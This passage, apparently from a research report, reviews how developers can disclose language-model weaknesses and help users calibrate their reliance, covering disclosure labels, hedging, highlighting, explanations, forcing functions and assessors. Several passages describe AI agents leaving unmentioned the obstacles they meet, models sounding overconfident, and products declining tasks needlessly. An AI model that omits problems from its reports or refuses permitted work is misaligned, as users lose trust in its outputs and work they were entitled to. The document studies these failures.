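Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. To make predictions, they trained a small program on the ratings, which works better than comparing the rows by eye. This program beat others that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The models tested were from the same generation as OpenAI's o1, so their profiles are out of date, but the method should work with newer models. Users wouldn't have to rate tasks themselves, because a language model can apply the written criteria, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

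This method still assumes that a model does worse as demands rise. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a similar belief, but with one ability instead of 18. If a model fails at a task that looks easy, one of the scales has to explain the failure. The scale for unusual questions might explain why Bhatia's puzzle model lost on nearly solved boards, which it had almost never seen in training. Some failures may not fit any of the scales, and the profile's predictions for those tasks would be confident but wrong.

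### Rewriting an average

A developer could also write plain statements about common tasks. The following example is invented, including all its figures. An imaginary Model X 3.1 scores 88% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions about household paperwork. The questions are of three types:

| Task | Questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a clause in a contract | 500 | 96% |
| Comparing two offers | 300 | 90% |
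| Reading a figure from a scanned table | 200 | 65% |

Someone who is willing to rely on a model that is right 80% of the time would see the 88% and use it for all three. For the scanned tables, the developer could publish this instead:

| | Reading a figure from a scanned table (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Right on 130 of 200 questions (65%) |
| Typical failure | Gives the figure from the row above or below, and sounds certain |
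| How to check | Find the row in the original and compare the figure |
| Version and date | Model X 3.1, standard chat settings, tested 14 November 2026 |

If a published statement describes a model's typical failure, users know what to look for and can check for it in a few seconds. If it also gives the model's version and the date, they can tell when it no longer applies. Developers more often publish scores, probably because someone has to read the wrong answers to find the typical failure.

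Measuring every skill this way would be expensive. A score of 65% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A developer that asked 200 questions for each of the roughly 14,000 skills in the European classification would need about 2.8 million answers for every new version. It could begin with the few dozen tasks that people most often give the model, but users with unusual tasks would still have to guess how well the model does them.

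### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon", to describe how hidden quality can ruin a market. Erlei and colleagues built a small market of this kind for AI. Their 330 participants judged skin photographs, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round they could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and a right answer earned them 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, while people working alone would be right about 55% of the time, judging by earlier studies.

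Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on an external test, but a third of the lemons also had a high accuracy label, like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly in use. The table shows how often delegating should succeed under this design and what participants gained from the labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | System chosen at random | System chosen by its label | Extra right answers per ten rounds with labels |
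|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

With six lemons, the label changes the best decision. Four of the six highly rated systems are good, so delegating to one of them succeeds 65% of the time, better than the 55% people could expect on their own. With nine lemons, only one of the four highly rated systems is good, so people should not delegate to any of them.

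The labels helped people choose better systems, but they didn't change how often people delegated. With or without labels, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, although delegating every time was best on average. With nine lemons, they delegated about a third, although they would have done better deciding for themselves. They learned little about the share of lemons over the 30 rounds.

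Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw a second label showing the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They got about three more right answers per ten rounds than people with no labels. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and so got about five fewer right answers over the whole experiment than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

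A capability profile might have similarly mixed effects. It could steer Carla to a better model for B tasks, but she would still have to compare the model's success rate with her own, and people may prefer their own judgment even when they know the numbers. Participants did have some sense of their own skill, since those who did better than the AI market on the loans and the reviews delegated less.

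The experiment differs from everyday AI use in two ways. The ten systems were replaced after every round, so participants couldn't get to know any of them, whereas most chatbot users stay with the same product for months. Each system also had one overall accuracy, so participants never had to trust it on one type of task and distrust it on another. A closer test would give people a single model and its success rate on each type of task.

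### Labels in other fields

Erlei and colleagues also review evidence from other fields, most of it about simpler products than AI. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, they improved their practices, and customers moved to those with better grades. Published ratings of health insurance plans changed which plans people chose. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to disclose and others often didn't, while mandatory labels revealed unfavorable information too.

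Report cards for healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but they also gave providers a reason to avoid riskier patients. AI developers could respond similarly to mandatory profiles by training models on the listed tasks and neglecting the rest. The scores in the profile would then improve faster than the model's overall abilities. Regularly changing the questions and having an independent organisation run the tests would help.

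### Why developers stress strengths

In theory, sellers should disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. The best seller discloses to stand out, the second best then discloses so that buyers don't assume it is worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This works only if disclosure costs little, buyers can verify the claims, and they treat silence as a bad sign. AI developers can choose favourable benchmarks, put poor results near the end, or hide them among details. A developer that publishes a 40% success rate on B tasks may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

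Under Akerlof's argument, developers of good models have a reason to want reliable labels. In the experiment's market, an answer was worth 27 coins on average from a good system and 4.5 from a lemon. If three systems in ten are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they should pay at most about 20 coins for an answer. A developer whose good system costs 22 coins to provide would then withdraw it, leaving buyers with the lemons. With a label that everyone trusted, the developer could charge up to 27 coins.

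Disappointed users also cost the developer money. Suppose 100 people who mostly have B tasks subscribe for one month at $20 because nobody told them the model is weak at B, and then leave. The developer has earned $2,000 by not disclosing the weakness. But it loses the same amount if five people with mostly A tasks also try B, get bad answers and cancel subscriptions they would otherwise have kept for another 20 months. Bad reviews can add to the loss, and OpenAI's quick reply to the complaints about GPT-6.2 suggests that it takes them seriously.

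However, this reply to the worry about incentives depends on users noticing the errors. Someone who never discovers that a legal answer was wrong doesn't cancel or complain, so the developer loses much less by staying silent about such errors. But users most need to hear about these errors, since they can't discover them alone.

### What the law requires

European Union rules on what companies must tell ordinary users mostly cover whether and how a company uses AI, and much less how well the AI works. Erlei and colleagues summarise three of these rules. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and AI-generated content must carry a label. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people how automated systems use their personal data. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain how they moderate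 and recommend content. None of these would require a chatbot's developer to tell Carla that it fails on 60% of B tasks.

The AI Act requires companies to disclose limitations, but not to the public. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and must explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must state their accuracy in the instructions for the organisations that use them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

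Erlei and colleagues think that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than long, detailed reports. Their experiment gives some support to simple labels, but even its "full disclosure" was only two labels per system, so it can't show that people do worse with a long document. A short mandatory profile would also need a rule about who chooses the tasks, because a developer that chose them could leave out the ones its model does badly.

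## Showing limits while the model is in use

A published profile helps Carla only if she reads it in advance and remembers it when a B task comes up. The product could also warn her next to the answer, when she has to decide whether to accept it. Ideally, the warning would make her reject more of the model's wrong answers but no more of its right ones. At best, most of the measures researchers have tested make people reject more wrong answers but also more right ones.

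### Saying "I'm not sure"

The simplest warning is a sentence expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw real answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…").

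| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But people with no AI still did best, and when an AI is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people more suspicious of it will help. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, so a developer that adds them may lose users to a rival whose model sounds more certain.

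The hedges in this experiment contained no information, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. Participants reacted to them anyway. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If p is the share of hedged answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = 15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

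in percentage points. The change is positive only when p is below about 57%. For Carla's model, a hedge on every B answer, where p is 40%, would raise accuracy on those tasks by about 4 points. A hedge on every A answer, where p is 95%, would lower it by about 10. If the model hedged everything, Carla would lose about 3 points on average. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so the break-even point is only rough, but they illustrate why hedges need to track accuracy.

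The loss might fade with time, because people who see the same hedge on every answer will probably stop noticing it, but then the benefit would disappear too. Numbers have the same problem, since the same percentage on every answer can be perfectly calibrated without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, compare this with a signal that gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. The second signal is poorly calibrated, but anyone who trusts only answers above 50% would make no mistakes with it. Someone who needed 90% confidence would never use the model, so the size of the number also matters when the stakes are high.

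Current training doesn't reliably make models hedge more when they are less accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. One reason, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers, whether or not those answers are right.

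How a model words its confidence also affects how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". But the figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, even though it means nearly the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases are weak evidence.

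Outside experiments, people seem to react only slightly to hedges. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users had shared publicly or donated to research. After an answer with a hedge, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, relative to carrying on with the conversation. The records can't show whether users checked the answer elsewhere. Neither the hedges nor the questions were randomly assigned, so this is a correlation.

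Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance. But it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test these measures with their actual users.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An answer often contains several claims, and the model's confidence may vary among them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' design to test whether more detailed warnings work better. The 192 participants answered medical questions with an AI that was again wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw red shading on words the model had given a low probability, and the fourth saw no warning.

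The shading had the opposite of its intended effect. Participants who saw it agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group with no warning, and agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Perhaps shading a few words makes the rest look verified. A word's probability is also a weak guide to whether a claim is true, since a model may split probability between two correct synonyms but assign a high probability to a wrong date.

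The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked on a source in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% with no warning, possibly because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. None of the three displays improved accuracy. The uncertainty estimates were often too low when the answer was wrong, so better estimates might have helped more.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also tested word highlighting, along with two other measures, on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. A standing reminder to verify the answer did, but only on one of the two tasks, and the paper warns that people may learn to ignore it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that some participants in the same experiment became more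 confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignoring it when they should have followed it.

On the logic problems, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

The largest highlighting experiment measured trust rather than accuracy. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, April 2025) reports results from 4,927 US adults who read AI-written search answers on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some saw orange highlighting on text the AI was uncertain about, and others also saw green on text it was confident about. Both displays lowered overall trust, though the one with green, which was meant to raise trust in some passages and lower it in others, lowered it less. Highlighting also made people spend less time on the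 answers, which is a bad sign if the aim is to get people to check them.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. An explanation could help a user spot a mistake, but it also makes the answer more persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment that separated the effects of explanations and sources. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

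| Participants' right answers | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped with both right and wrong answers, and helped most with wrong answers that had no explanation. The best choice therefore depends on how accurate the model is. With a model that is right half the time, people would answer 52.6% of questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and explanations. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% and 74.2% correctly, assuming their reactions to right and wrong answers didn't change with the model's accuracy. For an accurate model, the gain from accepting more right answers can outweigh the harm from accepting more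 wrong ones.

Explanations don't always fix underreliance, though. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people kept rejecting a model's correct predictions despite its explanations.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had eighty people check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Giving them arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but they did no better than people who used search alone. Showing search results and an explanation together did not help either. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the sources.

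Links help only if people open them and find useful information. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they were usually wrong. Theta's links were real and mostly accurate, but Li and Aral deliberately showed some people broken or invented links, which raised trust just as much as valid ones.

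An answer can also seem to have sources without showing any, for example by using the phrase "according to an official notice" without a link. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers a user could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Their software sometimes flagged harmless phrases, and they estimate that the real ratio between the two is nearer 16 to 1 than 24 to 1. The saved records may also have lost links that users saw at the time.

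An explanation that contradicts itself can unintentionally alert people to an error. Three of the twelve wrong explanations in the Theta experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. Since the contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, something else about those questions could explain part of the gap.

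A developer could use the same cue by asking the model a question several times and showing the user where its answers differ. This would catch errors that vary by chance but miss those the model repeats every time, which it might present as unanimous answers.

### Making people think first

All these warnings depend on people paying attention. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on a nutrition task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to click a button to see its suggestion, some had to answer on their own first, and others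 had to wait 30 seconds. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

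Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions but hardly changed their overall accuracy, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing reduced overreliance but seems to have increased underreliance, and in this task the two effects roughly cancelled out.

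People also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but didn't find the task more difficult. They liked and trusted the designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, forcing improved the results of people who enjoy mental effort from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing a replacement. People who don't enjoy it went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to people who need a reason to stop and think.

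*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tried a gentler version, in which the AI argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. This didn't improve appropriate reliance either.

Someone who asks a chatbot 40 questions a day would spend 20 minutes waiting if each answer were delayed by 30 seconds. On A tasks, 19 of every 20 delays would hold back a right answer. A product that could recognise B tasks could delay answers only on those, or ask for the user's own answer first. This would probably avoid much of the lost time, but Buçinca and colleagues' designs applied the same treatment to every question.

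### Teaching people where a model fails

An onboarding tutorial for new users could include examples in which they predict whether the model will succeed and then see the result. Villavicencio and colleagues list onboarding about a model's limitations as one of the main approaches to trust calibration, along with providing information and prompting people to think.

The examples need careful selection. If a weak spot makes up 2% of what people do with a model, 20 random examples have about a 67% chance of missing it. A developer that has measured both how well the model does on different tasks and how well people think it does could pick examples from the tasks where the two differ most. For example, it could show a success at multivariable calculus next to a failure at single-variable calculus.

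Earlier experiments suggest that clear, specific lessons can work. Most of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned which colour of question to give the AI. General training has worked less well. The consultants who received an introduction to prompting did worst on the case that GPT-4 couldn't solve.

Changing what people do may also be easier than changing the answers they reach. In interviews that preceded the Theta experiment, participants used ChatGPT first without guidance and then after seeing example prompts, such as one that asked for sources. They received sources in 17 of 48 cases before seeing the prompts and in 30 afterwards. But they changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right.

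Users may apply a lesson about one task to others where it doesn't hold, as participants did with their beliefs in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's experiment. At the rate they found, a tutorial that lowered trust in a model's reading of scanned tables by 30 points would also lower trust in the unrelated skill users try next by about 10 points. Showing the model's strengths next to its weaknesses should limit this.

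Updates can also make lessons about a model's limits outdated. Someone who learned in September 2025 never to ask a chatbot about clocks would have missed the next year's improvement, but the advice to check the clock yourself would still have been right. Lessons about how to check an answer should therefore last longer than lessons about what to avoid. A new version could also come with a few examples of what has changed. None of these experiments taught people a chatbot's specific weak spots and then tested them on a later version, so how long such lessons last is unknown.

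### Declining, redirecting and reporting obstacles

The product can also decline tasks that the model often gets wrong. If Carla's model declined every B task and left it to her, she would reach her best average, 82.5%, without knowing anything about the model. But someone who gets only 30% of B tasks right alone would do better with the model's 40%, so declining would lower that person's average from 67.5% to 62.5%. A fixed rule therefore helps some users and harms others. The model can avoid this by offering an answer with a specific warning and letting users choose whether to use it.

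Redirecting avoids this problem if something better is available. The product could send a B task to a stronger model, a tool such as a calculator, or a person. ChatGPT already chooses between models automatically, so the remaining difficulty is recognising which questions need help.

In Biswas and Lin's data, users were roughly twice as likely to dispute an answer, rather than simply carry on, if it contained a refusal, and almost three times as likely when they were looking for information. Some of these refusals may have been unnecessary, and others may have come from safety rules. If the model explained why it refused, users could at least tell whether it was following a safety rule or was unable to do the task.

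Models that work alone for hours also need to report what went wrong. Suppose Carla asks an agent to add up the invoices in three files and one file is missing. If the agent reports a total for the other two without mentioning the missing file, she has no reason to doubt the total, even though she could have found the file in a minute had she known. Automation bias makes an omission like this especially risky.

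OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol suggest that newer models don't automatically get better at reporting the obstacles they meet. Unreported obstacles became more common in two tests, even though the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI also reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so a developer can fix part of the problem without retraining the model. But the same model may leave out more in a product without those instructions, so users can't assume it will behave elsewhere as it did in Codex.

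### Models whose failures are easier to foresee

Developers could also try to make the model more predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but makes them at random. The first is safer because a person can take over after dark.

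PredictaBoard is a benchmark that applies this idea to language models. It pairs each model with an assessor, a program that reads a question and estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly. The assessor never sees the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead it, and the product can avoid running the model on questions it would probably fail. One measure of an assessor is the Brier score, the average squared difference between its estimates and the results:

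Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the estimated chance of success on question i, and vᵢ is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. In the paper's illustration, system A is right 66% of the time and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B is right only 50% of the time, but its assessor scores 0.029, so its failures are much easier to predict.

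Predictability can't be the only goal, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore combine it with accuracy. A user sets the highest error rate they can accept, and the product rejects the questions with the lowest estimated chance of a correct answer until the model's error rate on the rest is within that limit. The score is the share of questions that remain. In another illustration, a user who accepts one error in five could give one system 20% of the questions and a more predictable one 40%.

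Whether to prefer a high average or predictable failures depends partly on the user. Suppose model P gets 90% of A tasks and 10% of B tasks right, an average of 50%, while model Q gets 66% of both right, with errors at random. Users know this and choose the better option for each task:

| User's success rate alone | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 66% |
| 50% | 70% | 66% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% |

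P is better for anyone who gets more than 42% of the tasks right alone, even though its average is 16 points lower than Q's. Q is better for people who can't do much of the work themselves. High stakes also favour P, because someone who needs to be 80% sure could use it for A tasks but could never use Q.

People currently find it hard to predict how language models will perform. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which people predicted GPT-4's results only slightly better than chance. An assessor could make these predictions for them, but its estimate would have to appear on the screen, where people might misread it as they might any other warning. Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that users may trust a system too much because it has an assessor.

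Other methods assess an answer after the model has given it. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, ask the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions about its answer, such as whether it can explain it. They then train a simple formula that uses the probability of "yes" for each question to predict whether the answer is right. For GPT-4o mini, the formula had an AUC of 0.73 on school maths problems and 0.79 on programming problems. A single question about the model's confidence, also asked after it had answered, scored 0.55 and 0.52, barely better than chance.

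Subramani and colleagues estimate a model's confidence in its answers using the numbers inside the model as it writes. They score confidence estimates on how well they help people decide which answers to trust, with 1 as a perfect score. When six models had to call software tools, the models' raw probabilities scored 0.53, a simple statistical correction raised this to 0.78, and the internal numbers raised it to 0.88. For summaries of scientific papers, the internal numbers added almost nothing to the simple correction. The best method may therefore vary from task to task, as the models' abilities do.

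A developer could also try to make a model's failures match what people expect. For example, adding nearly solved boards to the training data of Bhatia's puzzle model would probably have fixed its failures on them. Developers could regularly test for easy tasks that a model fails even though it succeeds at harder versions, and train on those tasks first. Human projection would then mislead people less often. The average benchmark score might hardly change, because most benchmarks contain few such tasks.

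### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | Reduce it | Little change in the main test; likely to increase it if an accurate model hedges often | Moderate: one good experiment, with random hedges |
| Highlighting and scores | Mixed; word shading increased agreement with wrong answers | Mixed; highlighting can lower trust even in confident text | Moderate: three experiments, no clear gain in accuracy |
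| Explanations | Increase it | Usually reduce it | Fairly strong: several experiments agree on overreliance |
| Source links | Reduce it if the sources are good and people read them | May reduce it slightly | Moderate; invalid links also raise trust |
| Visible contradictions | Probably reduce it | Not tested | Weak: three questions |
| Making people think first | Reduces it | Probably increases it | Moderate: one experiment with a simulated AI |
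| Onboarding with chosen examples | Should reduce it on the tasks taught | Could reduce it if the examples include strengths | Indirect |
| Declining or redirecting | Should reduce it | Declining harms users who are worse at the task than the model | Mostly theoretical |
| Reporting obstacles | Should reduce it | Probably little | Developer's tests of models, not of users |
| More predictable models | Should reduce it | Should reduce it | Benchmarks only |
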